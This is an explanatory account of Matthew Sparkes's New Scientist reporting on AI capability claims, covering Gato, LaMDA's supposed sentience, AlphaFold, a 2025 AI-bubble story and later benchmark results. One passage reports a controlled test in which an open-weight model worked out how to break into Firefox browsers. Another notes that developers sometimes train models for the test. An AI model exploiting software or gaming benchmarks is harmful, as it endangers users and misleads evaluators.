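# Matthew Sparkes's New Scientist reporting on what AI language models can do

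## Who Matthew Sparkes is and what record this account uses

Matthew Sparkes is a technology reporter at New Scientist, a weekly science and technology magazine based in London. He covers many subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI), and some of his AI stories are about what the systems can do. The most prominent claims about their abilities often come from the companies that build them. Few readers can test these claims themselves, so they rely heavily on how news stories present them.

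### Career and beat

The basic facts come from *Matthew Sparkes*, a profile page on the membership website liveforever.club. It lists his job at New Scientist and his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science from the University of East Anglia. The site last updated those details in August 2021 but has kept adding his New Scientist stories, the latest from November 2025.

His career before New Scientist is harder to establish. The page *Matthew Sparkes* on ITPro, a British business technology site, lists 23 stories by a writer of that name. They seem to date from around 2008, since they cover the discovery of a remote "kill switch" in the iPhone and a serious flaw in the internet's address system that the security researcher Dan Kaminsky presented that year. The subject matter fits, so this may well be the same man, but the page has no biography, and a shared name and trade are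 not enough to confirm it.

In 2025 Sparkes wrote for New Scientist about space, nuclear power and weather apps as well as AI. The stories listed on liveforever.club include a mosquito's mouthpart used as a cheap nozzle for very fine 3D printing, a brain implant that let a paralysed man steer a virtual drone, DNA robots that copy themselves, and a robotic third arm that the wearer controls by breathing and eye movements. That selection leans towards medicine and enhancing the body, which probably reflects the site's interests more than his. A New Scientist contents list also includes his report on accusations that the US National Security Agency had interfered with cryptography standards to weaken them.

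A computer science degree helps with a technical paper on machine learning but much less with nuclear engineering or protein chemistry. A reporter covering this range of subjects presumably has to rely on outside experts for much of it.

In August 2025 Sparkes described himself as a journalist who has "spent years covering AI's pratfalls", which suggests he has seen many AI products perform worse than advertised. The description is light-hearted, and we can't infer from it what share of his AI stories were about failures, or whether he treated successes differently.

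Sparkes posted from the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the summit brought together governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academia, and the first day's roundtables included one on the misuse of the most advanced systems. Sparkes posted that reporters were confined to the media centre. If so, they could not watch those discussions and had to rely on official summaries and whatever delegates chose to tell them. The government, as chair, published its summary of the roundtables on the first day. A same-day summary is useful to a reporter on a deadline, but the government wrote this one after discussion with the people who had chaired the sessions, and a journalist outside the room had little way of finding out what it left out.

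### Language models, claims and benchmarks

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then answer questions and hold conversations. It handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that might follow. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely.

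The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous number of predictions. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, which makes it behave like an assistant.

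This has made it hard to agree on what the systems can do. A model trained on human text will write fluently about grief or quantum mechanics because people have written so much about both, so fluency alone is weak evidence of understanding. But the fact that a model predicts text doesn't rule out understanding. To reliably predict the last line of calculations that aren't in its training text, it needs some way of getting the answer.

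A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a certain thing. Some of these claims assert much more than others. "The model scored 90 per cent on this test" reports a measurement. "The model outperforms human experts" interprets that measurement, and depends on which experts took the test and under what conditions. "The model thinks like a person" is a broader claim, which people may dispute even if they accept every test result. News stories can move from the first kind of claim to the third within a paragraph, often because the company's announcement did so first.

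Reports of chatbot failures are capability claims too, so they need the same care and can go out of date just as a company's boasts can. A story about a chatbot that fails at simple arithmetic shows only that one version failed on certain questions on a certain day. That isn't enough to conclude that language models cannot do arithmetic, and a newer model may make that broader claim false within months.

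Much of the evidence in this field comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes AI systems easy to compare. One of the best known is MMLU ("massive multitask language understanding"), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, physics, history, law, medicine and ethics. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25 per cent. But benchmark questions may leak into later models' training data, and a high score on exam questions may not carry over to the work the exam is meant to represent.

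### Four questions to ask of a story

Four questions help in judging a story about a capability claim:

1. Who makes the claim?
2. What evidence supports it?
3. Who outside the company comments?
4. What caveat does the story attach?

The launch of Google's Gemini models in December 2023 is a good test case because much about it is public. There is no known story by Sparkes on Gemini, so the example tests the questions, not his reporting.

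The claim came from Google, which makes Gemini. Its *Introducing Gemini* reported that Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family, scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU, and called it the first model to outperform human experts on that benchmark. A company can be right about its own product, and usually knows more about it than anyone else does, but it also chooses which tests to publicise and how to run them.

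The evidence was a real measurement, but a narrower one than the phrase "outperform human experts" suggests. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimated expert accuracy at 89.8 per cent, and Gemini's lead over that estimate was about 0.2 points. On a test of roughly 14,000 questions, a score near 90 per cent could vary by about half a point in either direction depending on which questions were included, which is more than the whole lead.

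The method mattered even more, because two legitimate comparisons put Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's rival model GPT-4 in opposite orders. Google described a "new benchmark approach" that let the model reason before it answered hard questions. Gemini produced 32 worked answers to each question and gave the most common one if enough of them agreed; otherwise it gave its direct answer. With this method, Gemini came out ahead of GPT-4 by just under three points. Under the more usual procedure, with five sample questions and answers shown first, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 per cent, below the 86.4 per cent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

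Freethink's *Google’s new Gemini AI beats GPT-4 in 30 of 32 tests* quoted Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Mitchell had told MIT Technology Review that Gemini was clearly very sophisticated, but that it was "not obvious" that it was substantially more capable than GPT-4. Mitchell is independent in that she neither works for Gemini's maker nor has a stake in the result. Her independence doesn't make her right, but it removes one reason to doubt her, and she made only a modest claim about the size of the difference.

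In the body of the story, Freethink pointed out that Gemini's lead was often only a percentage point or two, over a model that had been out for nine months. The headline, which reported 30 wins out of 32, was also accurate, but people who read only the headline would have thought the gap was larger.

The contents list of New Scientist (2023) for 1 April includes an analysis by Matthew Sparkes titled "Are chatbots really able to think like people?". According to its one-line summary, researchers at Microsoft say artificial general intelligence (AGI) is within reach, while others are sceptical. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, but definitions vary, which explains some of the disagreement about whether it is near.

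The line attributes the claim to researchers at Microsoft, mentions that there is disagreement, and appears under a title phrased as a question rather than an announcement. It does not name the sceptics, give the evidence or name the model, which was very probably GPT-4. A Microsoft team had published a paper in March 2023 that described "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which made the model. If that was the paper, a fuller description of who made the claim would include the investment, and one would want to know whether the article mentioned it.

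Arguments of this kind have continued, although the models are now far stronger than those of 2023. According to a teaser in Live Science's *Artificial intelligence (AI) news, features and articles*, OpenAI presents its GPT-6 Astra model as bringing humanity to the threshold of AGI, and outside evaluators dispute that. It matters as much as before who is making a claim and what they measured.

### The record and its limits

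This account examines four New Scientist stories. Three are from 2022 and cover Gato, a DeepMind system that performs many different tasks; LaMDA, a Google conversational system that one of the company's engineers believed was sentient; and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The fourth, from October 2025, is about fears of a financial bubble in AI.

Sparkes's byline is confirmed for the October 2025 story but not for the stories on Gato and LaMDA. He probably wrote the LaMDA story, because The Gaudie, a student newspaper, attributes a comment on the affair to "Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist". No similar evidence has turned up for the Gato story.

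Sparkes also co-wrote, with four others, *How to think about AI… and how to live with it* (Gent, Russon and colleagues, 2023), a nine-page feature in the issue of 29 July 2023. It covered chatbots, image generators, AI fitness apps and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn of an "existential threat". A library record of the feature does not show who wrote which part, so its caution and enthusiasm cannot be credited to Sparkes in particular, and it is of little use for judging his work.

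This account is based on headlines, opening lines, contents lists, social media posts and other publications' references to Sparkes's articles. It does not draw on the complete text of any of the articles or on New Scientist's full archive. Nothing in these sources shows that he wrote a story naming GPT-4, Gemini or Anthropic's Claude models, which is weak evidence that he never did.

These gaps probably make the stories look more credulous than they are, because the opening lines of a news story tend to give the claim, while outside comment and qualifications tend to come further down. Headlines are also an unreliable guide to the reporter's own view. Editors write them at most magazines, so a sceptical question mark in a title may not be the reporter's.

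Prominent stories are also easier to find. LaMDA was international news, and other publications quoted New Scientist's coverage of it, while a short item on a minor chatbot would leave much less trace. Outside experts were probably already eager to comment on the prominent stories, so these are a poor guide to routine reporting.

Four stories are too few to establish Sparkes's reporting habits, even if they were drawn at random. If he quoted an independent researcher in only half of his AI stories, four randomly chosen stories would still all quote one about once in sixteen tries. If he did so in three-quarters of them, it would happen nearly a third of the time. The four stories here were not drawn at random, so they are even weaker evidence of a habit. They can show how he handled particular claims in those stories and whether the claims have held up.

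## Three claims from 2022: Gato, LaMDA and AlphaFold

### Gato and "the game is over"

DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced Gato on 12 May 2022. A week later, New Scientist ran a story headlined "Is DeepMind's Gato AI really a human-level intelligence breakthrough?" The only evidence that Sparkes wrote it is one published citation that credits him.

By then two claims about Gato were in circulation. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) presented it as a single network that could hold a conversation, describe pictures, play old Atari video games and control a physical robot arm to stack blocks. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's authors, made a much bigger claim on Twitter, writing that "the game is over" and that reaching AGI was now a matter of scale. He was answering an opinion piece on the technology site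 The Next Web, according to a report in The Independent quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI*. The "human-level" in New Scientist's headline fits his tweet much better than it fits the company's announcement.

Gato handles all its tasks the way a language model handles text, by predicting what comes next in a sequence, but its sequences can also include images and actions. Images are split into a grid of small square patches, and a button press on a games controller becomes a whole number. The movement of a robot's joint is continuous, so the software rounds it to one of 1,024 levels, each with its own token. A stretch of play becomes one long sequence of screens and button presses. During training, the network learns to predict the text and actions in such sequences, most of which are recordings of specialist programs that were already good at the task.

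To play a game, Gato can start from a recorded example that shows which task to do. It then predicts an action from the current screen, the game carries out the action and returns a new screen, and the cycle repeats. Gato uses the same network weights whether it is playing a game or moving a robot arm. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero had learned Go, chess and shogi, but only one at a time, and it had to forget each game before learning the next. MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model* called Gato's improvement on this small but significant.

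The main result in the technical paper, by Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022), also titled *A Generalist Agent*, is that Gato reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The scale behind that figure runs from random play to expert play:

score = 100 × (Gato's result − random result) / (expert's result − random result)

If random play in a game earns 100 points and the expert earns 1,100, Gato reaches the halfway mark with 600. The expert was usually the specialist program whose play Gato had learned to imitate, so the figure doesn't compare Gato with people. All 604 tasks were simulated control tasks, such as video games and virtual robots. The count therefore leaves out conversation and image captions, which Reed and colleagues called "rudimentary".

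Gato matched or beat an average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games, and at least doubled it in 11 of those, according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. With the real robot arm, Gato had to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. It succeeded in about 50 per cent of trials with block shapes it had not seen before, compared with 49 per cent for a specialist model. Although the arm failed about half the time, matching a specialist with a network that also plays Atari is arguably the most impressive of these results.

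De Freitas was arguing about where the method would lead. He did not say that Gato had human-level intelligence, and it did not. Gato was small, with 1.18 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. The Decoder's *Deepmind* explains that the team kept it small mainly because a larger model would have responded too slowly to control the robot arm. The team also trained two smaller versions, with 79 million and 364 million parameters, and average performance rose with size.

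That is some evidence for de Freitas, but it comes from only three models, the largest about 15 times the size of the smallest. GPT-3 was nearly 150 times larger than the largest of them, and the scores came from the kinds of task the models had trained on. Besides size, de Freitas listed safer and more efficient models, better memory, more types of data and "INNOVATIVE DATA" among the things still to do. Several of those are open research problems, and if they all count as scale, it is hard to see what result would have proved him wrong.

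Jacob Andreas, an AI researcher at MIT, raised the most relevant objection. He told MIT Technology Review that Gato is a "generalist" because it does many things, but that a general intelligence would adapt to tasks unlike those it had trained on, and "we're still quite far" from that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called Gato "far from being 'intelligent'" and said of the whole approach that "this doesn't really work". Marcus is independent of DeepMind, but he had argued for years against the field's dominant methods, including this one, and his reputation was at stake, as de Freitas's was.

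The doubts within DeepMind were perhaps more telling. The Decoder reported that Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist there, wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", and saw little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would produce human-like generalisation. Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, who co-wrote the Gato paper, declined to predict whether it led towards AGI, and Kay compared such forecasts to predicting the stock market. Reporters who presented de Freitas's tweet as DeepMind's position misreported the company. MIT Technology Review complained of "breathless" coverage that put DeepMind "on the verge" of human-level AI.

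Marcus was right about Gato, but his wider verdict now looks wrong, because large networks trained on huge amounts of data do a great deal of expert work. Whether they amount to AGI is still disputed. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and called Anthropic's latest model "almost" AGI.

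### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

New Scientist published "Has Google's LaMDA artificial intelligence really achieved sentience?" on 13 June 2022. Sparkes probably wrote it, judging from Roslin's *Ghost in the Machine* in The Gaudie.

Two days earlier, The Washington Post had reported that Google had suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings or experiences. Lemoine told the Post that if he hadn't known LaMDA was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who knew physics. The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* also quoted this remark. Lemoine described LaMDA as a colleague and tried to get it a lawyer.

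The paper on LaMDA, a family of language models for conversation, had come out five months before. The largest model had 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, first trained the system to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. (Daniel De Freitas, of Google, is not the Nando de Freitas of the Gato dispute.) The researchers then paid people to chat with it and had others rate whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. A reply counted as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful.

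From these ratings LaMDA learned to predict how people would rate a reply. In conversation it drafted several candidates, discarded those it judged unsafe and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability of a favourable rating. To take invented numbers, a dull but sound reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.1 would score 3.35. A more vivid one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would score 4.1 and win. So of the things LaMDA might have said about itself, the ones that reached Lemoine had already come through a contest that favoured sensible and engaging replies.

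To make LaMDA more truthful, Thoppilan and colleagues had people check its factual claims against outside sources and correct them, but they exempted claims LaMDA made on behalf of a character it was improvising. Their example was "I baked three cakes last week." The exemption makes sense for a chatbot that has to play characters, but it also means the fact-checking did little or nothing to discourage false statements about LaMDA's own life.

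The same paper shows that a single greeting, in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest, was enough to give it a role. After that it answered as the mountain, and told a user that Edmund Hillary was 33 "when he first reached the top of me". Raters judged 91 per cent of its messages in that role to be in character. Its use of the first person was not evidence that the character it played had a point of view. Thoppilan and colleagues noted that LaMDA learned by imitating human conversation and warned that people might ascribe a personality to it.

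Lemoine's main evidence was an interview that he and a collaborator at Google conducted with LaMDA in March 2022. Lemoine (2022) explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that they had joined several chat sessions into one and had edited some of their own prompts for readability, but never LaMDA's answers. The disclosure was fair, but editing the prompts is still a problem because a language model's answer depends heavily on the prompt. Early in the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed. In the introduction to another copy of *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine wrote that LaMDA wanted to be heard and to be "respected as a person", and that its argument at least deserved examination.

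Google replied that it had looked into Lemoine's concerns and that the evidence was against them. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality after he hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and took the matter to the US House of Representatives. Google fired him in July and called his claims "wholly unfounded". The company knew more about LaMDA than anyone outside it. But it was also planning products based on the model and would hardly have welcomed evidence that Lemoine was right, so its denial needed outside support as much as his claim did.

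Sparkes got comments from two people outside Google. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called LaMDA an impressive model but said that such systems are "not really sentient" and do a sophisticated form of pattern matching. Adrian Hilton, who directs an AI institute at the University of Surrey, thought that Lemoine had treated a thing as if it were human, as people often do.

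Hilton's comment explains how Lemoine could be sincere and still be wrong, but it doesn't show that he was. Weller's comment goes further but isn't quite enough either. Saying that a system matches patterns doesn't settle whether it has experiences while doing so, since one could describe a brain in similar terms.

There is a better argument against the transcript, which doesn't depend on knowing what sentience is. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that one would expect to see it if the claim were true and not otherwise. In terms of odds:

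odds after the transcript = odds before × P(transcript if sentient) / P(transcript if not sentient)

The training data for a model trained on human conversation will include many descriptions of fear, loneliness and the wish for respect, as well as a good deal of fiction about machines that become conscious. When someone asks the model whether it is sentient, and makes clear which answer they expect, it is likely to produce moving testimony whether or not it is sentient. The testimony therefore barely changes the odds that it is. A simple control would have been to ask LaMDA, in an equally leading way, to explain why it was not sentient. For the same reason, a chatbot trained to deny having feelings offers no useful evidence when it denies them.

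*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether a language model can be conscious, notes that LaMDA used the same Transformer architecture as GPT-3 and BERT, an earlier Google model. LaMDA differed mainly in its conversational training text and later tuning. Anyone who thinks LaMDA was sentient should probably think the same of several other models of the time, or else explain why training on conversation would make the difference.

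Lemoine's best reply was that no scientific evidence could settle whether LaMDA was sentient, "because no accepted scientific definition of 'sentience' exists", in a passage that Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) quotes. He wrote that people fall back on personal, spiritual or religious beliefs instead. His point about definitions weakens flat denials. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that there was no evidence of sentience, intelligence or self-knowledge in large language models, as the Taipei Times reported, but absence of evidence is a weaker argument when nobody has agreed on what the evidence would look like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thought that the lack of agreed criteria called for some uncertainty. Lemoine was not the only person to raise the possibility of machine sentience. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested in February 2022 that the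 largest networks might be "slightly conscious".

But the lack of a test weakens Lemoine's own claim at least as much. If no observation could show that LaMDA lacked sentience, it is hard to see how a conversation could show that it was sentient. Nobody can rule out a low probability of sentience, and that may still matter for how people ought to treat such systems, but it comes nowhere near justifying an announcement that one of them is a person.

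Sparkes seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In the phrases that Roslin quotes, he suggested that human minds are prone to take such performances "as evidence of true intelligence", especially from models built to mimic human language. He also wrote that it "remains unclear" whether enough training data could one day bring about "the genesis of an artificial mind". The second remark is about future systems and doesn't support Lemoine's claim about LaMDA. Many of the people mocking Lemoine that week left out this sensible caveat.

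### Headlines that ask a question

New Scientist's headlines on Gato and LaMDA are both questions containing the word "really". A writer who phrases a claim this way accepts that somebody has made it and that it deserves an answer, without endorsing or denying it. The "really" suggests doubt, and regular readers of news know that the answer to such a headline is usually no.

The alternatives to a question headline were riskier in 2022. A headline that put DeepMind "on the verge" of human-level AI presented one researcher's tweet as the company's forecast. CNN's headline, "No, Google's AI is not sentient", told readers more than New Scientist's question did, but it committed CNN to an answer that the evidence strongly supported and nobody could strictly prove. The Economist asked whether AI could become sentient, which is easier to leave open because it concerns what might happen rather than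 whether one program was sentient in June 2022.

Question headlines also have drawbacks. They show the words "human-level intelligence" and "sentience" to people who will never read the answer, and they make a weak claim look as likely to be true as false. They are also safe for the publication, since a question can't turn out to be false. The answer for Gato was plainly no, and New Scientist could have said so in the headline with little risk. The question about LaMDA was easier to defend, because the reasons for saying no were good but not conclusive.

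### AlphaFold, which Sparkes reported with enthusiasm

AlphaFold, which is not a language model, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. This helps biologists work out what the protein does and how a drug might bind to it. In July 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. Sparkes's posts about it that month were enthusiastic, with none of the doubt in the headlines on Gato and LaMDA.

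Like the claims about Gato, this one came from a company, but it had much better evidence behind it. In 2020 AlphaFold had entered CASP, a contest in which the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Entrants can't look up the answers, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold won by a wide margin, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory work. Nobody had comparable evidence that "the game is over", let alone that LaMDA was sentient.

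The choice of outside comment was weaker. The scientists Sparkes quoted included Ewan Birney, a director of the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge, who did not work for DeepMind and was well placed to judge how useful the predictions would be. But his institute had built the public database with DeepMind and hosted it, so the release was partly its achievement. By the standard applied to Melanie Mitchell's comment on Gemini, he was not an independent researcher. The full story should have mentioned the partnership alongside the quotation and ideally also quoted a structural biologist with no part in the project. It is unclear from the posts whether it did either.

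Such a biologist might have added that AlphaFold's 200 million structures are predictions of varying reliability. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and the institute rated only about 35 per cent of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45 per cent as good enough for many purposes. The predicted shapes of the remaining fifth, more than 40 million proteins, may be of little use. Some of those proteins have no fixed shape to predict.

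Even so, the enthusiasm has held up. Biologists around the world adopted the database, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. Birney had a stake in the project, but the blind tests had already given readers good reason to believe the central claim.

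## The AI bubble story of October 2025 and the models since

### Two claims in one headline

By October 2025 Sparkes was writing about whether AI was worth the money investors had put into it. New Scientist's headlines on Gato and LaMDA had been questions, but this time it stated that the bubble was "heading towards a burst" and that this would not mean "the end of AI".

Holburn (2025) copied the story's first paragraph into a post to an Australian mailing list, *The AI bubble is heading towards a burst*. In that paragraph, Sparkes wrote that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI "seem to have inflated a global financial bubble". He said companies and investors could be left with huge debts that the "meagre revenue" from current AI services would not cover, then asked what this meant for the technology itself.

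The headline combines two claims. The first is that investors have paid more for AI companies than future profits will justify, and the second is that people will go on using and developing AI after the companies' prices fall. Either claim can be true without the other, though evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence against the other.

A company's value depends on the profits investors expect from it. For a company that pays out all its profits, and whose profits grow at a steady rate, the textbook formula is

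value = next year's profit / (return investors require − growth rate)

Suppose investors expect a company to make a profit of $10 billion next year, expect that profit to grow by 5 per cent a year and require a return of 10 per cent. The company is then worth $200 billion. If they cut their growth forecast to 2 per cent, its value falls by more than a third, to $125 billion, although they still expect its profits to rise every year. A crash can therefore happen because investors expect slower growth, even if nothing is wrong with the product.

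A technology can also disappear without a bubble. If investors expect a product to sell for ten years and then vanish, and pay a price that reflects this, they haven't overpaid.

Customers may also get most of the benefit of a good technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 faster and considerably cheaper than the previous version. He thinks it is not appreciably better than the company's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. The speed and lower price are good for users, but investors were hoping that better models would bring in much more money.

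Some people in the industry accept both claims. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI, said that AI would transform the economy, but he also saw a bubble and expected many investors to lose heavily, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*. Taylor has an obvious interest in promoting AI but none in predicting a bubble, so his warning is the more persuasive claim. The usual precedent is the dotcom crash, when the Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002 while the number of internet users kept growing.

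### More debt, and no burst yet

The financial worries were widespread when Sparkes wrote. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in late October 2025 and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). An analyst at the bank UBS said AI-related debt was growing by $100 billion a quarter, a pace that "raises eyebrows" among people who have lived through credit booms.

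The same article describes "circular" deals, such as the chipmaker Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips. If OpenAI spends that money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales go up, but Nvidia has funded part of the demand itself. This makes it hard to tell from the sales figures how much customers would have bought without Nvidia's investment.

A year later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was now more likely to spread to others. The Bank expected the largest cloud computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The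 industry as a whole, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government.

AI shares had become volatile, and the Bank described repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) that, even after a sharp fall in the stock market, the Bank thought share prices looked high on some measures and depended heavily on AI delivering the expected profits. But the Bank found that AI investment had supported global growth and that problems had spread little between markets.

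So the debt that worried Sparkes has grown, but the bubble has not burst. That doesn't make the headline wrong, because it gave no date. A forecast this open is almost as safe for a publication as a question, since a crash in 2027 would seem to confirm it, and perhaps so would one in 2030.

The warning about debt also applies much more to companies without large established businesses. At 5 per cent interest, $305 billion of bonds would cost about $15 billion a year. Meta and the other giants can pay their share from advertising, cloud computing and other businesses, even if AI earns them very little. The London Institute's article gives two examples of companies in more danger, Cipher Mining and TeraWulf, which are bitcoin miners that have moved into data centres and paid for their expansion largely with debt.

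### What would become of the data centres

Two months before the bubble story, Sparkes asked in a social media post what would become of the data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity has grown at the same rate, about two-thirds of the capacity that existed in November 2026 was added after Sparkes's post.

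In earlier booms, investors often lost their money while the public kept what they had built. Britain still runs trains on lines that date from the railway mania of the 1840s. Data centres are less durable. Their buildings and power connections will last for decades, but the chips, which are the most expensive part, become uneconomic within several years as newer ones replace them. Someone who bought a bankrupt data centre cheaply could probably run AI models at a profit, but would have to replace the chips before long.

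The models themselves would survive more easily. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and a copy keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for October that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked out how to break into six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

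This is probably the best reason to believe the second half of the headline, though there is no way to tell whether Sparkes used it. That half is also a weak claim, because a crash could slow progress for years by making it impossible to pay for training much larger models, and still not be "the end of AI".

### What the models can do now

The models have improved greatly since October 2025. One of the clearest measures is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Its small, game-like puzzles come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by exploring. At launch, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent.

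By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a reported score of 99.9 per cent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model needed fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent.

Those scores come from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, so the model doesn't have to start over each time. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in a separate review. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the same setup. As with Gemini and GPT-4 in 2023, the choice of method can decide which company appears to be ahead.

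The adapted setup is defensible. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, points out that if OpenAI's products normally keep the model's reasoning between steps, a test that does so is closer to real use. But it criticises OpenAI's launch chart for putting Astra's adapted score next to the scores of older models tested under less favourable conditions. A reporter should give both figures, or at least say which setup produced the one in the headline. With either setup, the models' scores rose from almost nothing to at least 70 per cent in eight months.

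The models looked much less capable when Epoch AI's staff tested them on Epoch's own work. In October, the staff tried six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered newer models in November. Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, but none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

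A model can average 82 per cent and still complete no task to standard. Suppose a task has ten requirements, an employee must meet all of them, and a model has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each one. If the chances are independent, it will meet all ten about 14 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per requirement, it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real errors tend to cluster, but the example shows how a fairly modest improvement could take a model from failing nearly every task to completing most of them.

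Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch's tasks avoid much of this, but there were only 11, all from one research group, and the graders may have been stricter than an ordinary client because they were judging whether a machine could do their own jobs. Elsewhere, people are already finding the models useful. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as they acknowledge using specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold.

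These results make the job harder for a reporter who describes his beat as AI's "pratfalls", because the models still fail but in ways that are harder to see. Anyone can tell when a chatbot gets a sum wrong, but it took people who do research for a living to notice that the models in Epoch's research tasks recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A journalist who wants to report such failures needs expert graders and has to work fast. It was accurate to write in March 2026 that the best AI models could hardly begin puzzles that people could solve, but that was badly out of date by September.

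### A confirmed story about a language model

No confirmed story by Sparkes names ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini or Claude. But in *DeepMind AI with built-in fact-checker makes mathematical discoveries*, Sparkes (2023) reported a success for another language model of that period. DeepMind announced the system, FunSearch, on 14 December 2023. It combined a version of Google's PaLM 2 model with an automatic evaluator (The Next Web, 2023).

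FunSearch looks for short computer programs that solve a problem. The researchers write most of a program and leave one function for the language model to fill in. The model receives some of the best versions so far and writes a new one. An evaluator runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise scores it. Good versions go into a pool for the model to build on, and the cycle repeats many times.

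One of the problems was the cap set problem, which is related to the card game Set. It starts with the 6,561 points that have eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to choose as many as possible without any three lying in a line, where lines can wrap around from 2 back to 0. The best known answer had been 496 points, and FunSearch found 512.

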